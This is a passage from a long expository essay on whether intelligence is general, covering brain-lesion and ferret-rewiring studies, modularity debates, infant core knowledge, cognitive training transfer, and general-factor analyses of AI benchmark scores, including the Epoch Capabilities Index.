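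Two features of Cipolotti and colleagues' method make this less damaging to Duncan's view than it looks. Only 23 of the patients had no damage to the network, so the comparison group was small. They also measured the extent of damage as the share of a patient's lesion that lay inside the network. By this measure, a tiny lesion entirely inside the network counts as 100%, while a lesion 40 times as large with half its volume inside counts as 50%, even though it destroys 20 times as much of the network. They say their findings don't rule out Duncan's claim, and the right frontal areas they identify partly overlap with his network. Fluid intelligence clearly depends more on some frontal regions than on the rest of the cortex, but it is uncertain whether it depends on the whole network.

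Evelina Fedorenko, who worked on both the imaging study and the study of 80 patients, has also used the language network as evidence for specialisation. The network responds far more to sentences than to lists of invented words, and hardly at all to arithmetic or puzzles. This fits cases of aphasia, or loss of language, in which people can still do mathematics or play chess. These findings count against the idea that language is the general mechanism behind human thought, but the reasoning that survives aphasia may still depend on a general mechanism, the multiple-demand network. Woolgar and colleagues left out patients with obvious aphasia, and they accept that children may need language to develop some abilities that adults can later use without it.

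The multiple-demand network lies in roughly the same place in people with very different upbringings, which suggests that genes largely fix its position. This supports explaining general intelligence by the brain's architecture. But an adult who never went to school also has the network and still can't do long division. The network may determine how well people can organise an unfamiliar task without supplying the knowledge that most tasks need.

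### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

Experiments on newborn ferrets tested how far experience can change what a part of the brain does. Surgeons removed some of the brain areas that fibres from the eye normally reach, and the fibres grew instead into the relay station that normally passes sound signals to the auditory cortex. In *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, Roe, Pallas and colleagues found that these animals' auditory cortex contained a map of the visual scene instead of the usual map of sound frequencies.

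In a normal visual cortex, many neurons respond best to lines at a particular angle. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found such neurons in the rewired auditory cortex too, and they were as selective as those in visual cortex. Their arrangement was less orderly. The rewired cortex had 1.1 "pinwheels" per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in visual cortex. Pinwheels are points around which neurons preferring different angles are arranged like the spokes of a wheel.

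von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000), in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, asked whether the ferrets could use this cortex to see. They rewired one side of the brain and trained the animals to respond differently to lights and sounds. Destroying the normal visual relay on the rewired side made little difference. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex left the animals barely able to detect lights on the affected side, though they could still detect sounds.

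The online essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* treats these results as evidence that the cortex is one general learning device and that experience creates nearly all its modules. Anna Roe, who ran some of the early experiments, says in the interview *On curiosity, neuroscience, and building interdisciplinary bridges* that they made her think of the cortex's small columns of neurons as "ubiquitous and adaptable".

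Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, object that the ferrets only had to notice a light. Nobody showed that the animals used the neurons tuned to angles for anything. Makin and Krakauer think that auditory and visual cortex perform similar basic operations from the start, so the rewired cortex applied an old computation to a new input. In their view, no part of the cortex can take on just any function, even in infancy. They cite a study of mice in which a stroke destroyed the patch of cortex devoted to one whisker. Neighbouring cells that had already responded to that whisker could become more active, but no new cells took over the destroyed patch's function.

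Their objection defeats the claim that experience can turn any piece of cortex into anything. It is a much weaker objection to generality, because a computation that works equally well on sights and sounds is domain-general. The ferret experiments support the data view insofar as the input to a sensory area largely determines what it comes to represent. They don't show that the learning machinery is unimportant, since every ferret inherited it.

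The experiments don't refute LeCun's prediction about a scrambled optic nerve either, because the rewired cortex contained an orderly map of the scene, so signals from neighbouring points still arrived close together. A device that shuffled the fibres at random would remove this order.

### Could a general learner have survived?

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby made the best-known case that the mind is full of specialised modules, a view philosophers call massive modularity. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* quotes their description of the mind as "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs". In their view, each program deals with a problem that human ancestors faced, such as choosing a mate, avoiding predators or recognising faces.

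In *Origins of Domain Specificity* (1994), Cosmides and Tooby argue that a learner with no built-in content could not have solved these problems, for three reasons:

- Success means different things in different domains. A good rule for choosing food is a bad rule for choosing a mate, so a learner needs some way to tell what counts as an error in each.
- Some useful facts are invisible within one lifetime. Children of close relatives are more often unhealthy, but no young person could discover this by trial and error before choosing a partner. Natural selection, which acts over thousands of generations, can build in an aversion to incest.
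- The number of possible actions grows explosively. With ten options at each of ten steps there are ten billion sequences, and an animal that had to consider them all would starve.

Like the no-free-lunch theorem, the argument shows that a successful learner needs some built-in biases, but not that the learner needs a separate program for each kind of problem.

In *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning* (2005), Dan Chiappe and Kevin MacDonald accept that evolution built in specific motives, such as hunger, fear and affection, and argue that these can define success for a general mechanism. A hungry person can use the same reasoning to set a trap, plan a trade or open a tin, without having inherited a program for any of these tasks. Such a mechanism is useful when the environment changes too fast for natural selection to keep up. They argue that working memory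 and fluid intelligence evolved because they help people find new ways to reach long-standing goals.

Motives deal well with the first of Cosmides and Tooby's reasons, and an inherited aversion can deal with the second. The explosion of possibilities is harder to answer, since a motive sets a goal but doesn't reduce the number of ways to reach it. Learning from other people is one solution, because a child who copies a competent adult can skip most of the bad sequences of actions.

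Cosmides and Tooby also have experimental evidence from a well-known puzzle. People see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, and choose which to turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is A and 7, but most people get it wrong. They do much better when the rule has the form "if you take the benefit, you must pay the cost" and the task is to catch cheats. Cosmides and Tooby attribute this to a module for detecting cheating. Critics reply that people also do well with other kinds of rule if the wording makes it obvious what would break the rule.

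Evidence from a brain injury is harder to explain this way. *Selective Impairment of Reasoning About Social Exchange in a Patient with Bilateral Limbic System Damage* (Stone, Cosmides and colleagues, 2002) describes a man who reasoned much worse about cheating than about safety precautions, even though the two kinds of problem had the same logical form. This result suggests that the brain handles some social reasoning separately, but it comes from a single case and can't show whether the man was born with that separation or acquired it.

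In later work, Cosmides and Tooby distinguished "dedicated intelligence", which solves one recurring problem, from "improvisational intelligence", which lets people invent solutions to new ones. They think improvisational intelligence grew out of many specialised parts working together. Chiappe and MacDonald also accept that people are flexible in this way, so the two sides disagree mostly about how that flexibility arose.

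### General intelligence in other animals

Animals offer another way to test whether evolution favours general mechanisms. Pothos and Widdows observe that pigeons can find their way home over more than 100 kilometres, but nobody calls a pigeon clever for this because nearly every pigeon can do it. They contrast this with chimpanzees that devise solutions to unfamiliar problems and crows that make hooked tools to catch insects.

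Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the evidence in *The Evolution of General Intelligence* (2017). In one experiment, Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks that relied on different senses and motives, and a single factor accounted for 38% of the differences in the mice's performance. Burkart and her colleagues conclude that results from rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence, but they think researchers still have to show that the factor predicts flexible problem-solving, especially in primates.

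A later analysis by Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), *How General Is Cognitive Ability in Non-Human Animals?*, found weaker evidence for a general factor in animals. It combined 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tasks, which averaged only 0.185. Animal tests are often unreliable, which lowers correlations, but a general factor still looks much weaker in animals than in people.

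Burkart and her colleagues usefully distinguish two kinds of module. Primary modules develop automatically and have fixed content, while secondary modules are skills that an animal learns and practises until they become fast and automatic. In humans, reading is a good example of a secondary module. Literate adults read words without effort, and part of their visual cortex responds specially to writing, but writing is only about 5,000 years old, so nobody evolved a module for it. Speed, automaticity and a fixed place in the brain are therefore poor evidence that a mechanism is innate, though many arguments for massive modularity rely on signs like these.

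Burkart and her colleagues also think that general intelligence evolves most readily in species whose young learn from others, because guidance makes the benefits of a learning ability outweigh its drawbacks. This supports the curriculum claim, but architecture also matters, since a species must first inherit the ability to benefit from guidance.

### What infants begin with

Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, argues that humans inherit a small number of mental systems rather than many. In *What Babies Know* (2022) she describes six systems of "core knowledge", for objects, places, shapes, numbers, agents that act on goals, and social beings. She thinks these systems let infants learn quickly by picking out what is worth learning about.

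Infants can't answer questions, so researchers measure how long they look at things, on the assumption that they look longer at what surprises them. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object Permanence in Five-Month-Old Infants*, showed babies a box and then raised a flat screen in front of it, like a drawbridge. The babies looked longer when the screen seemed to swing through the space where the box stood than when it stopped at the box. They seemed to expect a hidden object to stay where it was. Infants also have a sense of number, though it is much rougher than an adult's. At six months they can tell 8 dots from 16, but not 8 from 12.

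Infants can learn a lot in five months, so these experiments can't show that the knowledge is innate. Experiments with newly hatched chicks provide better evidence. Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011), in *Intuitive Physical Reasoning About Occluded Objects by Inexperienced Chicks*, raised chicks without letting them see one object hide another. The chicks still searched for a missing object behind a screen big enough to conceal it.

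Experiments on neural networks show that some of this knowledge can come from experience, given a suitable learner. In *Intuitive Physics Learning in a Deep-Learning Model Inspired by Developmental Psychology*, Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022) trained a network on simulated scenes. After the equivalent of 28 hours of visual experience, it reacted to impossible events much as infants do, but only if its design divided scenes into separate objects. In *Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), a group that included LeCun, used a network without this built-in division. It learned by predicting abstract summaries of the missing parts of videos, and after only a week's worth of film it did better than chance on tests of intuitive physics. Networks that predicted individual pixels did little better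 than chance. So built-in knowledge of objects may be unnecessary, but the way a system learns still matters.

Claims about infants' social knowledge have held up less well. An influential 2007 experiment suggested that babies prefer a puppet that helps another puppet over one that hinders it. When Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories, the babies chose the helper only about half the time.

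Core knowledge is evidence that the mind does not start completely blank, but it is compatible with general mechanisms. Spelke herself thinks people go beyond the core systems by combining them, with the help of language. A few innate expectations about objects and numbers can support a wide range of later learning, just as a convolutional network's single assumption about images helps it recognise thousands of things.

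### Learned ways of learning

Robin Hanson credited culture with most of the content of human minds. Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), against the usual account, that culture also supplies some distinctively human mental mechanisms, including imitation, language and the ability to work out what other people are thinking. She thinks that children inherit many such mechanisms from their society, and compares the mechanisms to mills and mental content to grist.

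On her account, genes contribute fairly little: a sociable temperament, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and more powerful versions of the general learning and control mechanisms that other animals have. A baby who smiles and sees a parent smile back could learn to connect the feeling of smiling with the sight of a smile. Enough connections of this kind would amount to an ability to imitate.

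Heyes's account of imitation would be wrong if newborns could imitate, as many psychologists used to believe. Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, tested 106 infants four times in their first nine weeks. The infants were as likely to stick out their tongues after seeing some other gesture as after seeing an adult do so. Some evidence also suggests that people learn to work out what others are thinking through conversation. Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had grown up with an early form of a new sign language. Adults with few signs for thoughts and beliefs found it hard to predict what a mistaken person would do, and they improved as they learned such signs.

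Heyes's case is weakest for language. Children everywhere acquire it early and without much formal teaching, and critics doubt that general learning mechanisms could manage this alone. Even if Heyes is right about everything, her theory needs a strong general learner to build the gadgets, so experience doesn't replace architecture. A gadget is learned and then becomes part of the system that learns, like a language model's ability to pick up a task from a prompt.

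### What schooling improves

If experience shapes mental ability, schooling ought to raise test scores. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob tested this in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), which combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people. People with more ability tend to stay in school longer, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob used three kinds of study that reduce this problem:

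| Comparison | Gain per extra year of school |
|---|---|
| People who had the same scores earlier but then spent different lengths of time in education | 1.2 IQ points |
| People educated before and after a law changed the length of compulsory schooling | 2.1 IQ points |
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 IQ points |

The studies of birthdays tested children who were still at school, so some of the gain they found may fade. The other two kinds mostly tested adults, and the benefit was still visible in old age. Nobody knows whether the gains from successive years add up, so multiplying these figures by 12 would be a mistake.

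Schooling raised scores on every broad type of test, perhaps because it increases general intelligence (g), or perhaps because it teaches many separate skills. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) compared these explanations in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?*, using 1,091 Scots who took tests at the age of 11 and again at about 70. In the best-fitting model, education improved particular skills directly and had no effect on g. The study was observational and covered only one group of people, so it doesn't settle the matter, but the result fits well with the claim that school improves many abilities by teaching many skills.

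### Why practice rarely spreads

Transfer is improvement on one task caused by learning another, and far transfer is transfer between tasks that have little in common. If people could train a general ability directly, practising one demanding activity should improve performance on very different ones. Companies have sold memory games on this promise, and some schools teach chess or music partly in the hope that it will help with mathematics.

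Most of the evidence suggests that training one mental skill does little to improve unrelated ones. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) reviewed 87 publications on working memory training. People improved at the tasks they practised and at similar ones, but the review found no convincing benefit for reasoning or schoolwork when the comparison group had also done some kind of training. Such a comparison group matters because people who know they are getting special training may try harder on the final test. In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019) combined earlier meta-analyses of memory training, video games, music and chess. After they corrected for such expectations and for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average effect on unrelated skills, known as far transfer, was zero.

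Some studies have found far transfer. *Near and Far Transfer: Is Music Special?* (Bigand and Tillmann, 2022) reanalysed the music studies and found a small benefit. In *The Impact of Working Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills*, Berger, Fehr and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial in which children aged six and seven did the training during ordinary lessons. The trained children later did better at geometry, reading and a test of fluid intelligence. These benefits became fully visible only after about a year, and three years later the children were about 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic track at secondary school. If the result holds up elsewhere, earlier trials may have tested for far transfer too soon, because children with slightly better working memory would need time to learn more before their scores improved.

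The failures count against a general ability that people can strengthen by exercising it on one task, but not against a general mechanism that people use whenever they learn. One learning mechanism could store chess knowledge when a person studies chess and medical knowledge when the same person studies medicine, without itself improving. Experiments show how specific the stored knowledge can be. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random.

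The idea of a general mechanism makes other predictions that could count against it. Damage to the mechanism should make it harder to learn many unrelated things, and a second task that occupies the mechanism should interfere with all of them. The evidence on frontal damage and on reasoning while distracted supports these predictions, though not perfectly.

### A mixture, in disputed proportions

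Burkart and her colleagues consider a mixed model the best supported for both people and other vertebrates. In this model, some specialised mechanisms develop automatically, and general learning builds others from experience. Findings on human brains fit this model well. A language network and a multiple-demand network lie side by side, and literate adults also have a reading area that only schooling could have produced. A mixed mind can be very flexible without being able to learn everything, so the model alone doesn't show whether Hassabis or LeCun is right.

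Researchers still disagree about how much is inherited and how much is learned. Spelke attributes more to inheritance than Heyes does, and the studies of chicks and newborns each support one of them on a different point. Researchers would have to control an infant's experience to measure how much its knowledge of objects or minds depends on that experience. They can do this with chicks and neural networks, but not with children.

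Researchers also have not settled whether the multiple-demand network is a general mechanism or a cluster of specialised ones that usually work together. This matters because the network is the most direct evidence that people have any general-purpose machinery. The case for a general mechanism would be much stronger if the same human neurons took part in arithmetic, navigation and social reasoning. If each task used different neurons, the generality would come from how the brain combines specialised mechanisms, which is close to what Cosmides and Tooby mean by improvisational intelligence.

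## Whether the abilities of AI systems rise together

If general intelligence is one thing, a machine that improves in one area should improve in others too. Language models are convenient for testing this because researchers can give hundreds of them the same benchmarks. Researchers can also train copies of one model on different subjects and compare the results, which nobody can do with people.

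### A general factor in benchmark scores

The first studies borrowed factor analysis from psychology, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a mental test. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues, including Andrew Conway, the co-author of process overlap theory, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modeling. The factors were substantially correlated. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reports that comprehension correlated 0.51 with reasoning, 0.43 with language modeling and 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's number of parameters.

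A much larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), found a single dominant factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73. The study also found a smaller factor for knowledge, reading and writing. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call what they had found "achievement", because they saw little sign of fluid intelligence.

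Three 2026 studies report that one factor dominates performance on widely used benchmarks: *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?*. Zhu counted the same model at different reasoning settings as separate configurations.

| Study | Models or configurations | Benchmarks | Variance explained by the first factor or component |
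|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) gives a similar figure of almost 70%, but finds up to three factors stronger than chance would produce.

These shares are well above the 40% to 50% typical of people, but this doesn't necessarily mean that models are more general. A collection of models includes old, weak ones and new, strong ones, so it resembles a group of toddlers and adults taking the same tests. In Demetriou and colleagues' study of children, for example, much of the correlation between abilities came from differences in age.

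Krakauer suspects that the general factor is already breaking up. On four benchmarks, its share of the variance was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among models released after that, when developers began to release models specialised for reasoning. But the last group contains only four models, which can differ along at most three dimensions, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. Zhu used a leaderboard from July 2026 with many more models and still found one dominant factor.

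### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The research organisation Epoch AI summarises many benchmarks in one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They wanted to compare models over long periods, which is hard because benchmarks soon become too easy and testers stop using them. Their formula predicts the score of a model *m* on a benchmark *b*:

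score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope α determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. With a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 2, a model of capability 2 scores 50%, a model of capability 3 scores 73%, and a model of capability 0 scores 12%.

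A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. This lets the index compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. If an old model was tested only on benchmark X and a new one only on benchmark Y, the scores of a third model tested on both connect them. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

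The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The online essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of each step depends on modelling assumptions, as it does for IQ. A rise from 140 to 150 is the same gain in capability as a rise from 130 to 140 only if the formula is right.

The index also can't prove that models have one general ability, because its formula assumes they do. Ho and colleagues say that a single number doesn't fully capture what a model can do. The evidence for a general ability is how well that number predicts scores, and it accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results. The errors differed between developers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than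 predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI looked for further dimensions in benchmark scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance. A second was borderline statistically significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps on a computer, and relatively bad at vision and some kinds of mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

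In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* reported that Claude models were still better at software than their general level would suggest, but that their weakness in mathematics might be shrinking. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within one point of their general level in mathematics. These comparisons can't show whether mathematics or programming has improved faster over the years, because the method scales every subject to rise at the same overall pace, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains.

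Zhu tested how much information a single number leaves out by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. On four benchmarks of professional work and tool use, the average of the others accounted for 77% of the variance. Using three factors raised this to 81%, but the advantage disappeared when Zhu used decision trees instead of linear formulas. A buyer could therefore learn most of what the whole table shows from one number, at least when comparing models as varied as these.

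### Why scores can rise together without a common ability

Scores on different tasks can be strongly correlated even when the abilities behind them are separate. For example, a hundred companies might each sell a box of 12 programs, one for chess, one for translation, and so on. The programs share no code, so improving the chess program does nothing for the translator, but richer companies hire better engineers for all 12. If a company's budget accounts for 70% of the variance in each program's quality, and the rest is unrelated luck, the scores of any two programs will have a correlation of 0.7. The first principal component will then explain (1 + 11 × 0.7) / 12 = 72.5% of the variance, about as much as in real language models.

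Real models differ in much the same way as these companies. Newer ones generally have more compute, more data and better training. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks in different categories (0.68) as between those in the same category (0.79). But Epoch AI warns that a sample covering many years inflates such figures, because a model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test.

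Researchers have tried to remove this effect. Kearns subtracted the score that a model's size would predict, and the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu subtracted the effect of release date instead, because companies rarely publish the size of their newest models. The first factor's share of the tests' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the estimate of this drop is very imprecise, with an interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

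Neither correction settles the question. Correcting for release date may remove the effect of a real general ability that has grown over time. It also doesn't account for other differences, since two models released in the same month may have had very different budgets. The general factor is good evidence that leading models are broadly better than weak ones, but only weak evidence that a single ability inside them is responsible. Thomson's sampling model raised the same problem for psychologists.

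Epoch AI describes the two possibilities as a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and models improve across all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming did not make its models equally exceptional at advanced mathematics.

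### Training in one subject and testing in others

Experiments can distinguish these possibilities better than correlations can. Since 2024, developers have trained many models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes successful lines of reasoning more likely. Researchers can train a model this way in one subject and then test it in others.

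*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether gains in mathematics spread to other areas. Huan and colleagues first examined more than 20 public models trained to reason. Most of those that had become good at mathematics had not made matching gains in other areas. The researchers then trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. Copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other areas, while copies trained to imitate written solutions often lost general abilities. Whether a gain spreads therefore depends partly on the training method.

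Whether training in one area improves a model's abilities in others also depends on what the model has already learned. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled 92,000 problems in six areas. Models got better at mathematics, programming and science even when they were trained in a different area. For logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, they needed training in the same area to improve much. Cheng and colleagues point out that the first three subjects are common in the text used for models' initial training, while the others are rare. This fits the view that breadth comes from varied data, and that later training brings out skills the model had already partly learned.

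Training in one subject can also hurt performance in another. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Yu Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 billion parameters on mathematics, programming or puzzles. Training on mathematics improved performance on puzzles, and vice versa. Training on programming improved performance in the other subjects for models already trained to follow instructions, but tended to reduce it for models without that training.

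In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu, Guertler and colleagues trained a small Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, by having it play a simple form of poker against itself. They reported that it improved by 8.6% in mathematics and 8.4% in general reasoning without practising either.

A gain in mathematics after practice at poker may have little to do with poker, though it looks like the far transfer that studies of human brain training have mostly failed to find. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues rewarded another Qwen model at random. Its score on a mathematics test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. The random rewards contained no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model could already do. Random rewards did little for models from other families.

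These experiments suggest that the truth lies between Epoch AI's two extremes. Improvement spreads, which counts against the idea that a model is a collection of unrelated programs, but it spreads unevenly and mostly to related or familiar subjects. The models were also small. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, offers a hint of wider transfer. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, it scored 64.9% on a benchmark in which it controls a simulated two-armed robot. Its predecessor scored 27.6%. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic says the model can control robots even in tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. But Anthropic is comparing two of its own products, which differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the training produced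 the gain.

### Jagged abilities

Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "jagged intelligence" in 2024 for the mixture of brilliance and incompetence he saw in language models. The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* illustrates it with two cases. In the summer of 2025, AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. A few months later, a software engineer told leading chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive, and they told him to walk.

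Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind. Ethan Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, reports that a single request led Fable 5.2 to turn a small keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console with six games. It had to work out how to control the keys by reading the code of two existing apps. Mollick still calls the model "jagged" because it falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but he finds the gaps harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants.

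Models with similar overall scores can have quite different strengths. In September 2026, Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* compared the two leading models of the time on nine benchmarks, with GPT-6 Astra ahead on five and Fable 5.1 on four. Astra led by 12 points in scientific work on a computer and by 10 in automating business tasks, while Fable led by almost 8 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Two months later, Mowshowitz found the newest models tied at 62 on a widely used overall index, with Fable 5.2 at its second-highest setting. Yet OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims more than double Fable 5.2's pass rate on a set of legal assignments.

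AI systems are also weak at learning on the job. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* introduced a benchmark that tests whether models improve with repeated attempts at a complex board game, and concluded that they struggle to. This weakness matters most to people who, like Voss, define general intelligence as the ability to learn.

Jaggedness is compatible with the general factor. Suppose three models score 80, 85 and 90 in mathematics and 20, 25 and 30 in common sense. The scores in the two subjects are perfectly correlated, yet every model is much better at mathematics than at common sense. Karpathy contrasted language models with people, whose abilities he described as highly correlated, but models' abilities are highly correlated too. Models look strange because the tasks they do well differ from the ones people do well. Goldfeder and colleagues could fairly add that people would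 look just as jagged if language models set the standard.

### Generalists against specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues predicted that specialised systems would beat general ones, and gave folding proteins and folding laundry as examples of jobs for different AIs. The results so far vary by field.

In mathematics, general systems have overtaken specialized ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, built for formal proofs and geometry, solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, general language models with extra training in reasoning solved five.

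Robot control is a harder test for a language model because it is so far from text. Fable 5.2 nevertheless did better on the robot benchmark than most AI systems built specifically to control robots. Some of those specialist systems may still be ahead, and the benchmark used simulated arms, which are easier to control than real ones. The result still counts against the expectation that a broad system will do badly at a physical skill.

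Protein modelling tests Goldfeder and colleagues' example more directly. AlphaFold, which DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins, is the best-known successful specialist. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but has fewer restrictions. Hindustan Times reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.2 found a new way to predict the structure of a whole capsid, the protein shell that can deliver a gene therapy, and accurately modelled 28 of the 34 it attempted. One model therefore appears useful for both proteins and robot arms. To show that it beats a specialist, however, someone would have to run a program such as AlphaFold on the same 34 capsids. A language model that can run software may also use specialised programs itself, in which case its results depend partly on them.

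Chess is the strongest example of specialist systems outperforming general ones. In August 2025 the data-science site Kaggle held a chess tournament for eight general language models. OpenAI's o3 won, but the play was at an amateur level, while the free chess program Stockfish can beat any human. Newer language models may play much better. The transformer design doesn't prevent strong play, though. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a transformer with only 270 million parameters on 10 million games that Stockfish had annotated, and it reached grandmaster level in fast online games. As with general language models, the range of its abilities came from its training data, which in this case covered only chess.

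Specialisation may also work best on top of a general model. OpenAI offers a configuration of GPT-6.2 Astra for lawyers and says it scores higher on the legal benchmark than the ordinary version. Goldfeder and colleagues could count this as a success for specialists, but the lawyers' version is built on a model that can do far more than legal work.

Their argument was also about finite resources, and none of these comparisons holds resources equal. Stockfish runs on a phone, while Fable 5.2 needs a data centre. Stockfish is the obvious choice for someone who needs only a chess move. The 2026 results undermine the stronger claim that a broad system cannot compete with specialists at all.

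### Generality without a hidden quantity

If one number predicts scores well but may not correspond to anything inside a model, perhaps researchers should stop looking for intelligence and just measure breadth. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose exactly this. They separate three assumptions that they find behind most tests of machine intelligence:

- Generality: a system should do well on a wide range of tasks.
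- Stability: a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence.
- Realism: a real inner property called intelligence produces success on the tasks.

They think researchers need only generality, which they define as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks. This definition assumes nothing about what causes the performance. They also argue that intelligence tests predict usefulness poorly, since models that do better on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, don't always rank higher with users. That is a good reason not to rely on one test, but their argument seems to conflict with the high correlations that Epoch AI and others find across many benchmarks.

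Dhar and colleagues illustrate the argument with three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. One trains robots for all three sports and succeeds. Another trains them only for handball and badminton, and fails at polo. The third tries to build in "athletic intelligence" and fails because, in their view, the sports make incompatible demands. But Dhar and colleagues assume this failure. If balance and hand-eye coordination helped in all three sports, the third engineer might do best. Experiments are needed to find out whether tasks have such common requirements.

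An average also hides whether a model fails at hard tasks or at easy ones, so Dhar and colleagues add a second measure. They arrange tasks by difficulty *h*, and write ψ(h) for the model's success rate at each difficulty. With h̄ as the average difficulty weighted by success, the spread S and the generality Γ are

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh  and  Γ = 1/S

On this measure, a general system succeeds at everything up to its limit, while a specialist's successes are scattered. But the formula as written penalises ability. A model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has S² = 1/12, so its generality is about 3.46. A model that does the same up to difficulty 2 has S² = 8/12, so its generality is only about 1.22. The measure would need a correction for ability level before anyone could use it to compare a weak model with a strong one.

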